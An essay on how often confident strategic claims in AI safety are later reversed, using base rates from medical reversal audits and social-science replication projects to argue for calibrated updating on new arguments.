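# How often confident strategic claims in AI safety are reversed, and how far to update on new ones

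## What counts as a strategic claim and what counts as a reversal

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of the field is technical research on those systems, and part is argument about strategy, such as whether developers should slow down, what they should publish, which laws to ask for, and where a young researcher should work. People often make strategic arguments with great confidence, and some of those arguments have lasted only a few years.

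In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause scaling its models or delay their release if its safety procedures could not keep up. Many people based plans on such promises. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who helped write the first proposal for such policies, puts voluntary conditional commitments first in the field's 2024 plan for buying time. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops the commitment to pause.

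Suppose somebody had argued in 2023 that such promises would slow a dangerous race. How much should that argument have persuaded a careful listener? There was already public reason for caution, because Anthropic had announced the policy as an early iteration that would almost certainly need "course correction". There are also more general reasons for caution, based on how earlier confident claims turned out.

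### Strategic claims, findings and forecasts

A strategic claim is a claim about which course of action makes advanced AI go better or worse, or about a fact that the choice depends on. Examples are "voluntary pause commitments will slow the race" and, if someone's plan depends on it, "governments will act once a model can help to build a biological weapon". When a company withdraws a promise, it weakens the belief, held by people who relied on the promise, that a company under competitive pressure would keep it. The promise itself is not a claim, so withdrawing it is not in itself a refutation.

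An experimental finding describes what happened when someone did a particular thing to a particular system. For example, a team might train a filter to block dangerous requests and count how many get through, and another team can repeat the count. A forecast states what will happen and by when, such as that AI will write nearly all software by 2028, and anyone can check it on that date. A strategic claim compares two futures, only one of which takes place. If someone claims that safety commitments will slow the AI race and the race continues anyway, they can always reply that it would have been faster without the commitments.

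Strategic claims also tend to have more parts. The 2024 plan described in *Have we already lost?* was to buy time with conditional commitments, use that time to have AI systems do research, and turn the research into technical and political solutions. *Have we already lost?* lists the plan's four main assumptions, which were that there would be political will for conditional pauses, that people could not solve the technical problems without AI help, that fairly weak systems could do much of the useful work, and that researchers could specify the problems well enough to hand them over. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 41%. This figure is only a rough guide, because real assumptions are seldom independent and a plan may survive the failure of one. Still, someone who finds each assumption plausible can easily overestimate the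 plan's chance of success.

### Four outcomes

Medicine has a tested way of sorting claims by how they fared in later research. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, Ioannidis (2005) compared prominent studies of treatments with later studies that were similar in size, larger, or better controlled. His categories also apply to strategic claims, with slight changes to their names, and the examples are his.

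| Outcome | What later evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The opposite effect, or none | Nurses on hormone therapy had 44% fewer coronary events in an observational study; a randomized trial of 16,608 women found 29% more |
| Shrunk | A real but smaller effect | Two trials found that stents cut the need for repeat procedures by 31% and 42%; pooled trials of almost 10,000 patients suggest about 10% |
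| Upheld | The claim stands | Statins lower the risk of coronary disease, as pooled trials confirm |
| Unresolved | Nobody can yet tell | One trial found that spironolactone reduces deaths in severe heart failure; by 2005 there was no similar trial to check it against |

A medical claim counts as "reversed" whether the treatment turned out to be harmful or ineffective, though the difference would matter to a patient. Later evidence indicated that hormone therapy did harm. Two large observational studies and a trial had linked vitamin E to less heart disease, but it had no effect in a bigger trial.

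The line between shrunk and upheld needs a convention. Ioannidis counted an effect as shrunk if the later benefit was half the original or less, or if it proved short-lived or confined to certain settings. Strategic claims rarely come with a number to halve, so sorting them takes more judgment. The unresolved category is also wider than his, which included only treatments that nobody had adequately retested. A strategic claim may be tested by many events and remain unresolved because people disagree about what the events mean.

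Any verdict on a claim is also provisional. Ioannidis warned that there was no proof the later studies were correct, since they might differ from the earlier ones in their patients or in the other drugs those patients took. This warning applies even more to strategy, because the later evidence is usually a few years of history that nobody can rerun.

### Two routes to reversal

A claim can fail because it was wrong when somebody made it, or because the world changed afterwards. Hormone therapy is a case of error, because women's arteries did not change between the first study and the trial. The physician Adam Cifu, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion*, uses "reversal" only for error ("We were wrong all along"), not for treatments that worked and then stopped working. In strategy, claims fail through changed circumstances too often to leave those cases out. Anthropic (2026) recalls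 that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy; they now browse the web, run code and operate computers. A safety argument that assumes a model can only talk may have been sound in 2023, but is unsound now because circumstances changed.

Logicians who study belief change draw the same distinction. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) sets out Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms, in which revision corrects beliefs about a world that has not changed, and update adjusts beliefs to a world that has. (In everyday talk, "updating" on an argument covers both.) Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that revision requires the propositions to be static, but not the world itself. A proposition that includes a date keeps the same truth value as the world changes. "Companies will keep their pause commitments" has no date, so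 if companies break them, the claim may have been wrong when it was made, or conditions may have changed since. If the claim was "Companies will keep their pause commitments until 2030, whatever the political climate", it was wrong from the start. Most strategic claims are about the future but give no end date, so they implicitly forecast that present conditions will last.

Often the evidence cannot show whether a claim was wrong from the start or became wrong later. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who believes that a bird, Tweety, has a broken wing and then learns that the wing is sound. The wing may have healed or may never have been broken, and the observation alone does not settle which. Anthropic's account of its own policy includes both an initial misjudgment, since capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than the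 company had expected, and a later change, since the political climate shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

### What 100 old claims say about the next one

A base rate is the share of claims in a defined set that had a given outcome. A list of famous failures does not provide a base rate because it leaves out the claims that held up. A new claim's reference class is the set of past cases it is compared with.

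Suppose 40 of the 100 confident claims in a reference class later failed, and someone now makes a new claim with the same confidence. A listener who knows nothing else about it, and has no reason to think it differs from the others, should give it a 40% chance of failing. That 40% is the listener's prior, which is what they believe before taking a piece of evidence into account.

Now the listener learns that the new claim has survived a serious attempt at refutation by a capable opponent. Suppose that 45 of the 60 claims that stood had survived such an attempt, and 10 of the 40 that failed. Then 10 of the 55 survivors failed, so the new claim's chance of failure drops from the base rate of 40% to a posterior (the probability after the evidence) of 18%. Of the 45 claims that had not survived such an attempt, 30 failed, so a new claim in that group would have a 67% chance of failure.

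*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that a scientific finding is less likely to be true when few of the relationships researchers test are real, studies are small, methods are flexible, and money or prejudice is involved. The corresponding facts to ask for about a strategic claim are how many rival arguments were circulating before this one caught on, how much direct evidence supports it, how freely its author could have chosen the premises, and who gains if people believe it. It also helps to know how the claim reached the listener. An argument that spread because it was striking should be compared with other striking arguments, whose record may be worse than that of claims in general.

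The 40% itself depends on what counted as a failure and how unresolved cases were counted. In Ioannidis's audit of treatments, later work replicated 44% of all the claims of benefit, but 59% of those that anybody had retested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* puts the share for the same audit at 79% if a statistically significant result in the same direction counts as replication.

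The reason claims fail also affects how much to doubt a new one. If all 40 failures were errors from the start, the new claim has a 40% chance of being wrong on the day one hears it. If all 40 claims were instead true at first and became false at a steady rate over ten years as circumstances changed, the new claim is probably true today, and a plan that needs it for only two years runs a risk of about 10%. Immediate doubt makes sense in the first case, but in the second it makes more sense to keep plans shorter and check periodically that their premises still hold.

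### Being wrong and losing value

The probability that a claim is wrong does not by itself determine how much the expected value of acting on it should fall, though people often assume it does. Expected value is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each of the 100 claims recommends an action that does 10 units of good if the claim is sound, and 60 of them are sound. The average then depends on the results of acting on the other 40.

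| Effect of acting on the 40 failed claims | Average value per claim |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| None for 30 of them, 10 units of harm for each of the other 10 | 5 |
| 10 units of harm each | 2 |
| 20 units of harm each | −2 |

The chance of being wrong is 40% in every row. In the last row, acting on the claim is a mistake even though the claim is more likely right than wrong. Conversely, an idea with a one in ten chance of being right is worth trying if it would do 100 units of good and trying it uses up 2, since the average gain is 8. Sound claims can also do less good than expected. If half of the 60 sound claims turn out to be worth 5 units instead of 10, every row of the table loses another 1.5. Statisticians deal with this kind of overstatement by shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards a prior value, and moves noisier estimates further.

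### Crucial considerations

Some arguments change the direction of a plan as well as its details. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these crucial considerations in his 2014 Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. He defined a crucial consideration more formally as one that "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". His example was a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle might have been pointing in any direction, so the careful calculations about water no longer help.

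Bostrom's more worrying point was that crucial considerations come in sequences, which he called deliberation ladders. His main example was whether to fund nanotechnology. Its uses in medicine and clean energy are a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Somebody will develop it anyway, though, so it is better that responsible people do it first. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, so an early start gives more time. However, it would be safer to have superintelligent AI first, since it could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the reverse, so one should oppose the funding. But open opposition would antagonize the scientists whose cooperation one needs. Bostrom saw no reason to think the sequence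 ended there. Each step sounds reasonable, and a listener who acted with full conviction at every step would have changed sides six times.

A mistake about direction (whether a project helps or harms) does more damage than a mistake about the size of its effect. Suppose a project looks worth 10 units and the next best is worth 5. If the first is really worth 4, choosing it loses 1 unit compared with the alternative but still does some good. If it is really worth −10, choosing it loses 15 units, and doubling the effort doubles the harm. People may also have to dismantle the teams, laws and alliances built for it, which is harder than scaling back a project that did less good than they hoped.

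Bostrom therefore proposed deciding whether we want more or less of each of the big quantities before asking how easily anyone can affect them. He tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware and a lead of many years for whichever project develops AI first. He could not tell whether faster or slower economic growth would be better.

He also advised anyone who meets a new argument with radical implications to avoid hasty action, especially irrevocable action, and to assume that changes in expected value are "probably smaller than they appear", because new crucial considerations keep turning up. He did not say how much smaller. His ladders illustrate how a conclusion can flip, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

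## Medicine: how often accepted findings and practices were overturned

Researchers in medicine have been counting failed claims for more than twenty years. Some take published claims and check what later studies found. Others take trials of treatments that doctors already use and count how many treatments failed. Their estimates range from 4% to 56%, and much of that spread arises because the teams counted different things and used different denominators.

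### Famous claims followed forward

In 2005, Ioannidis audited every study of a treatment or preventive measure that had appeared in a major journal between 1990 and 2003 and been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these 49 studies, 45 claimed that the treatment worked. Later studies contradicted 7 of the 45 (16%), found a much weaker or narrower benefit for another 7 (16%), and replicated 20 (44%). The remaining 11 (24%) had not been adequately retested.

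Later evidence contradicted or weakened the findings of non-randomized studies much more often than those of randomized trials. In a randomized trial, treatment is assigned at random, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in other ways. In an observational study, people or their doctors choose the treatment, and those who choose it may already be healthier or more careful. Six of the 45 studies were not randomized. Later evidence contradicted four of these and found a smaller effect for another, while the sixth, a report on 22 patients with a rare leukaemia, held up. Of the 39 randomized trials, later evidence contradicted three and found smaller effects for six.

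With only six such studies, five of which failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The seven contradicted studies also cover only four treatments, since three were about vitamin E and two about hormone therapy, and five of the 20 replicated studies were about statins. Ioannidis also cites a review of liver research by Poynard and colleagues, who judged that 60% of the conclusions published between 1945 and 1999 still held in 2000. In that review, randomized studies did no better than the rest. Ioannidis suggests that famous observational studies may fare worse because they attract more attempts to test them.

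Randomized trials whose findings were later contradicted or weakened tended to be smaller, with a median of 624 patients against 2,165 for the others. In one trial of 200 patients, an antibody appeared to almost halve deaths from a type of severe infection. In a later trial with more than ten times as many patients, deaths were 11% higher with the antibody, a difference that could be due to chance.

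By the time of the audit, later evidence had contradicted the reported effect or found a smaller one for eight of the 23 randomized trials from 1990 to 1995, but for only one of the 16 from later years. Ioannidis warned that the count for the later trials might rise. A low failure rate among new claims may only mean that nobody has had time to test them.

To check whether famous studies were less reliable, he also matched each one with a less-cited study of similar design from the same journal and year. Of the 38 matched studies that reported a benefit, later evidence contradicted 2 and showed a smaller benefit for 8, a combined 26%, compared with 31% for the famous studies. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the audit gives no firm evidence that famous claims are less reliable than others in the same journals.

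### Very large first effects

*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) looked at what happens to results that stand out for the size of their effect rather than for how often they are cited. It examined 85,002 comparisons from the Cochrane Database, a collection of reviews that pool trials of the same treatment, and defined a very large effect as an odds ratio of 5 or more. The odds ratio is the odds of recovery with treatment divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering.

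In 9.7% of the comparisons, the first published trial had a statistically significant effect of that size. Pooling these trials with others shrank 90% of the effects and lowered the median odds ratio from 11.88 to 4.20. If 10% of patients recover without treatment, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 57% recover with it, and an odds ratio of 4.20 means that 32% do. The treatment still looks worthwhile, but the gain has dropped from 47 percentage points to 22. The true gain may be even smaller, because the pooled figure includes the first trial.

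The main explanation is the winner's curse, meaning that results selected for being large overstate the truth on average. The first trials with very large effects had a median of only 18 events (the recoveries, deaths or other outcomes that a trial counts). With so few events, a handful of lucky cases can multiply the odds ratio, so selecting the largest results also selects the luckiest trials. The overstatement was greater when a very large effect appeared only after earlier trials had found smaller ones. Of those effects, 98% shrank when the trials were pooled, and the median odds ratio fell from 10.02 to 2.60.

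In 46 of 500 topics the team sampled, the pooled effect stayed very large with strong statistical support, though none of the 46 concerned deaths. Across the whole database, the team found one treatment with a large, well-supported effect on mortality and no major doubts about the evidence. It was a way of oxygenating the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure. Ioannidis told the Los Angeles Times, in *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012), that probably "most interventions that are effective have modest effects".

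The same thing happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors badly needed early answers. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares small and large trials of the same treatments. On average, the small trials put the odds of a bad outcome about 15% lower than the large ones did. For small trials that came out before the first large one, the gap was about 19%.

When a first medical result was dramatic, the effect usually turned out to be considerably smaller but in the same direction. This is perhaps the most useful finding in the medical literature for someone who has just heard a dramatic argument.

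### Trials that had already passed a check

Claims that have passed strict screening are reversed less often. In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues followed 408 randomized trials that a service for family doctors had summarized in the early 2000s. The service scans 102 journals a month and keeps studies that have a low risk of bias and measure outcomes that matter to patients. In 2019 the researchers compared each trial's conclusion with a current medical reference work. They judged that 35 conclusions (9%) had been reversed and 359 had not, and they could not decide on the other 14.

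Of the 35, 18 were treatments that had looked better than the alternative and later did not, and the other 17 were treatments that looked better only in later trials. In 2003, for instance, a trial of 184 children with sore throats found that the steroid dexamethasone did not bring useful pain relief any sooner. By 2009, pooled trials of such steroids in 369 children showed relief starting about six hours earlier. Ioannidis counted only failures of positive claims, so his 16% is not directly comparable with this 9%. Ruchon and colleagues also counted trials that nobody had retested as "not reversed" and had no category for effects that shrank, so their 9% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

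In one of their examples, circumstances changed. For decades doctors recommended aspirin to prevent heart disease in people without it. Then smoking declined and the population's risk of heart disease fell, so aspirin had less to prevent, but it still harmed the stomach and gut.

### Anti-arrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

Doctors also adopt treatments before anyone has tested them in a large trial. In *The reversal of cardiology practices*, Prasad and Cifu give the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) as a leading example of a later trial overturning such a treatment.

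After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Cardiologists knew that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, which doctors could confirm on a heart recording. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives, and American doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s.

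CAST began in 1987 to test that last step. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and enrolled in the main comparison only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on an active drug or receive a placebo. In 1989 they stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. According to the full report in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the excess came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, with 43 such deaths against 16. The trial went on with a third drug, moricizine, and that part also ended early. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without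 it.

Two of the three steps in the argument were true. Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms, and nobody could detect this by counting the beats they suppressed. Ioannidis's audit contains two more claims that relied on a stand-in measure. Researchers had inferred a clinical benefit from better blood oxygen in one and better blood chemistry in the other, and later trials contradicted both inferences.

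Strategic claims often have the same weakness. Counting the companies that have signed a safety commitment is much easier than finding out whether the commitments make a catastrophe less likely.

### Established practices put to the test

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) gives a sense of how common cases like CAST are. It reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice, 981 tested a new one and 363 tested one already in use. Of those 363, 146 (40.2%) found the practice no better than a lesser or older alternative, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and 79 (21.8%) were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive tests, slightly more than half of the practices failed.

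Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* for 2003 to 2017 and to later years of the *New England Journal*. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice. In 415 of these, an established practice failed. They dropped 19 cases in which a systematic review of all the evidence disagreed with the trial, leaving 396 reversals.

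Specialists have since counted reversals in their own fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reports 64 reversals in three cancer journals. The practices had been in use for a median of nine years before the trial that overturned them, and in one case for 50. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* lists 52 reversals in six journals from 2015 to 2019.

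The table shows how the share of reversals changes with the denominator.

| Audit | Reversals | Share of all articles | Share of tests of any practice | Share of tests of an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues (one general journal) | 146 | 7% of 2,044 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues (three general journals) | 396 | 6% of 7,036 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
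| Haslam and colleagues (cancer) | 64 | 1% of 5,592 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials* (digestive and liver disease) | 52 | 1% of 5,898 | not given | 25% of 212 |

### Why one literature gives 13%, 24% and 40%

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that 13% of the trials in these journals (396 of 3,017) overturned an accepted practice. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, and a trial cannot reverse a practice that nobody has adopted. Excluding them leaves 1,644 trials and raises the share to 24%. This higher figure is more useful for judging accepted practices because it measures how often they fail when somebody tests them.

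Confusing the two can make existing practices look better supported than they are. Haslam and colleagues take their 4% as a sign that most cancer practices in use have good evidence behind them, but two thirds of the trials they counted tested new treatments and so provide no evidence about practices in use. Among the trials that did test practices in use, the share is 13%, which is still low compared with the other audits.

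The gap between 24% and 40% is harder to explain, since both figures refer to established practices. Reversals made up a similar share of all tests in the two audits, 13% in 2019 and 11% in 2013, but the 2019 team classified 54% of tests as being about an established practice, against 27% in 2013. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if guidelines recommended it or if they could document any regular use outside trials, including use in another country. When the journal's reviewers asked whether this was too permissive, the team called it a fair point and listed it as a limitation.

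A broad definition would tend to lower the failure rate, because treatments that few doctors have adopted are much like new ones, and published trials of new treatments usually succeed. In the 2013 audit, 756 of the 981 articles on new practices (77%) found the new practice better than the old. The two teams also reviewed articles from different journals and years, and the later team counted only randomized trials, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

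The reversal rate depends as much on what counts as a "reversal" as on the denominator. Prasad told Medical Xpress, in *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013), that the practices on his list "never worked", though he added that the findings were not the final word. Such trials cannot show that a practice never worked. One of the 396 reversals in the later audit is yearly breast screening for women in their forties. The trial recorded 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer in the screened group, with a margin of error from 34% fewer to 4% more. This result does not prove a benefit, but it is far from proving that there is none. Another reversal, of the sleeping pill zopiclone, comes from a trial with 16 patients on the drug and 12 on placebo. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. Counting only those lowers the share of established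 practices reversed from 24% to 13%.

Official advice changes less often than trial results might suggest. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials* found reversals in 25% of tests in digestive and liver medicine. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compares successive editions of 129 guidelines over three decades and lists only 11 recommendations that a medical society withdrew without a replacement. A guideline usually contains many recommendations, so 11 out of 129 is not a failure rate for recommendations. Still, the small count suggests that waiting for an official retraction is a poor way to learn which practices have failed.

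None of these samples quite matches a new strategic argument. The 24% and 40% are for practices that were already in use when someone decided to test them. A person hearing a new claim is more like a doctor reading one of Ioannidis's 45 studies on the day it came out. That study had at least a 16% chance of being contradicted later, and about the same chance of its effect turning out to be much smaller. Most strategic claims also have nothing like a randomized trial behind them, and the few nonrandomized studies in his audit held up much worse.

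### Do only doubtful practices get tested?

The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, objects that the 40% comes from an unrepresentative sample of practices. Researchers choose which practices to test, and the decision to run a trial suggests that somebody already doubted the practice. Prominent journals may also prefer to publish reversals. On this view, the audits cover a minority of practices that were already in doubt, and the rate for medicine as a whole is lower.

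The objection is reasonable, and it could greatly change the estimated share of unsound practices. Suppose researchers test the 200 most doubtful of 1,000 practices, and 80 fail. If only 10% of the other 800 are unsound, the overall share is 16%. If the untested practices are as bad as the tested ones, it is 40%. We cannot tell from the audits of published trials which figure is closer to the truth.

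A practice can escape testing for reasons unrelated to its merits. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, treat unproven practices as a separate risk from those that trials have contradicted. One reason for the lack of tests is that a company has little to gain from checking whether a product that already sells really works. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry alone had paid for 9% of the trials behind their reversals, whereas industry funded between 35% and 49% of the trials in a large public registry. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of trials with negative results are never published, which would make the published count of reversals too low.

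In intensive care, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on results that have not been repeated. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, a 2026 study protocol, summarizes a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices tested in trials published in leading journals. Other researchers had tried to reproduce the results for only 66 of them, and in 56% of those cases, or about 37, the new results were inconsistent with the original. The overall failure rate is 23% if all 92 unrepeated results are sound and 82% if none are. Novella's objection is a reason to favour the lower part of that range, but not to count the 92 as confirmed.

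## Social science: what large replication projects found

Several teams in the social sciences have chosen published findings by a fixed rule and replicated them, meaning they repeated the studies with new data. This partly avoids the selection problem of the medical audits. By the most common measure, about half of the findings replicated, and most effects were smaller the second time.

### The SCORE replications

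The largest of these projects is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026) reports the results of replication attempts on 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, political science, sociology, education and business.

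The team drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, keeping the mix of journals and years representative, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. The papers tested were not a random subset of these, because each replication needed researchers with the right skills, time and money. Researchers started work on 198 papers and finished 164, about one in nine of those eligible. Psychology's share grew from 24% of the original sample to 35% of the completed replications. Nobody knows whether the non-random selection raised or lowered the success rate, but it depended mainly on what was feasible, not on whether anyone doubted the claim.

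Each team wrote down its plan in advance, submitted it to independent reviewers, and used the original materials where it could. The new studies were larger, with a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the originals. Their median power, meaning the probability of detecting an effect as large as the one first published, was 99.6%.

The main test of success was whether the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By convention, a result is significant if a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. By this test, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and giving each paper equal weight lowers the figure to 49.3%. With the same weighting, 40.4% of the replications found no significant effect and 9.7% found a significant effect in the opposite direction.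 If none of the original effects had been real, chance would have produced a significant result in the opposite direction about 2.5% of the time, so some of the claims probably pointed the wrong way, at least in the new setting.

The replications also found smaller effects than the original studies in 80% of the papers. Correlation measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, and the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, compared with 1% for a correlation of 0.10.

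Success rates ranged from 42.5% for the 24 economics papers to 63.1% for the 13 education papers, but with so few papers the difference could easily be due to chance. Political science is perhaps the field closest to claims about how companies and governments will behave. About half of its 15 papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

### What "half" means

Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other definitions of success. The share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table gives six of the thirteen results.

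| What counts as success | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Old and new data together show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
| The new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have had a one-in-three chance of detecting it | 69% |
| The researchers involved judge that the finding replicated | 51% |
| The new data alone show a significant effect with the original pattern | 49.3% |
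| The new data alone give strong evidence for an effect (a Bayes factor above 10) | 35% |
| The original effect size lies within the new study's margin of error | 28.6% |

The highest figure is generous because it reuses the original data, and every original result was positive. The lowest comes from a strict test, which a real effect can fail by being much smaller or much larger than published.

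The claim that half of social science fails to replicate relies on one definition of replication among many, the significance test. A government deciding whether a cheap programme does any good would want a more lenient definition, though 74.8% is probably too optimistic. If the programme is expensive and worth funding only when the published effect is about the right size, 28.6% is closer to the relevant figure. None of the thirteen figures is an estimate of how many claims are true.

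Earlier projects produced similar rates. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) and judged that 39% had replicated. Camerer and colleagues replicated 61% of 18 economics experiments in 2016, and 62% of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. *Many Labs 2* (2018) retested 28 psychology findings in dozens of countries, and 15 (54%) replicated. These samples are small, and the teams chose their studies in different ways, so the figures do not show that economics is more reliable than psychology. In SCORE, psychology did slightly better than economics.

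### Checking the same data again

A finding can also fail because the analysis contains a mistake, or because another reasonable analysis gives a different answer. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 of the SCORE papers and could get it from the papers' authors in only 144 cases. They repeated the published analysis for 143 papers, including some for which they obtained the data from the original sources. They got exactly the published numbers for 54% of these and at least roughly the same numbers for 74%.

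Much of the difficulty in reproducing results came from missing data and code. The Center for Open Science reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that analysts at least roughly reproduced 91% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% of papers for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers a further 100 studies. For each study, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data using methods they chose themselves. Only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original paper, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% showed no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% showed an effect in the opposite direction.

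Economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code have a better record. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and 375 co-authors, 2026) reproduced more than 85% of the published claims in 110 articles from such journals. After changes to the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, while 6% of all estimates changed direction. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that these articles date from 2022 and 2023, whereas most of the SCORE papers were published before journals adopted their strictest rules on sharing.

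In Brodeur's project, the median effect after reanalysis was 99% of the published one. In SCORE's replications, which used new data, the median correlation was 40% of the original. The two projects examined different papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shrinkage comes from the results the first dataset happened to produce rather than from faulty calculations. Rechecking the reasoning of a strategic argument, like reanalysing old data, can expose a mistake but adds no new evidence.

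Passing one kind of check is also a weak predictor of passing another. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that the correlations between SCORE's measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability ranged from −0.23 to 0.30, although the way the team selected studies probably distorted one of these correlations.

### Can anyone tell in advance which claims will fail?

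SCORE began as an attempt to find a cheaper substitute for replication. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, who conceived the programme at DARPA, imagined a kind of credit score for scientific claims. SCORE therefore collected predictions from both people and machines about which findings would replicate.

Two groups of people predicted whether claims from about 3,000 papers would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcome of the replications. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and then gave their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares these predictions with 37 completed replications. The markets classified 73% of them correctly and the discussion groups 68%, compared with about 50% expected from a coin toss. If forecasters are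 equally good at spotting successes and failures, a claim they predict will fail has about a 70% chance of failing, up from about 50% without the prediction. With only 37 cases, the markets' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%.

Predictions had been somewhat more accurate in earlier tests. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pools four studies with 103 replications, and both survey and market predictions had correlations above 0.5 with the results. Across SCORE's human and machine predictions, the median correlation with replicability was only 0.23. Experience may not improve predictions much. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and experienced forecasters both did better than chance, with no significant difference between them.

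*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's three automated systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. A later public contest had better results, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*. The contest scored each team by the average squared gap between its stated probabilities and the outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a team answering 50% every time would score 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. Of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

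In the third round only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The models could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones, since 61% of the claims in their top fifth replicated and 29% of those in their bottom fifth did, but their probabilities were too high. One likely reason is the change in base rate. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, of which 52% and 55% replicated, while the third used claims from a project on health behaviour, of which 46% did. The teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected the same rate again. If so, even a small mismatch in the base rate was enough to hurt their scores, although the two sets of claims were far more alike than either is to a set of arguments about AI strategy.

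### Do striking claims fare worse?

The 2015 psychology project recorded how surprising each original finding seemed. The more surprising findings replicated less often, with a correlation of about −0.24. If the relationship is roughly linear, the replication rate for the more surprising half of the studies would be about 18 percentage points lower than for the other half. This is the most direct evidence that striking claims deserve extra doubt. But it comes from only 100 studies in one field, and surprising findings may also have had weaker data.

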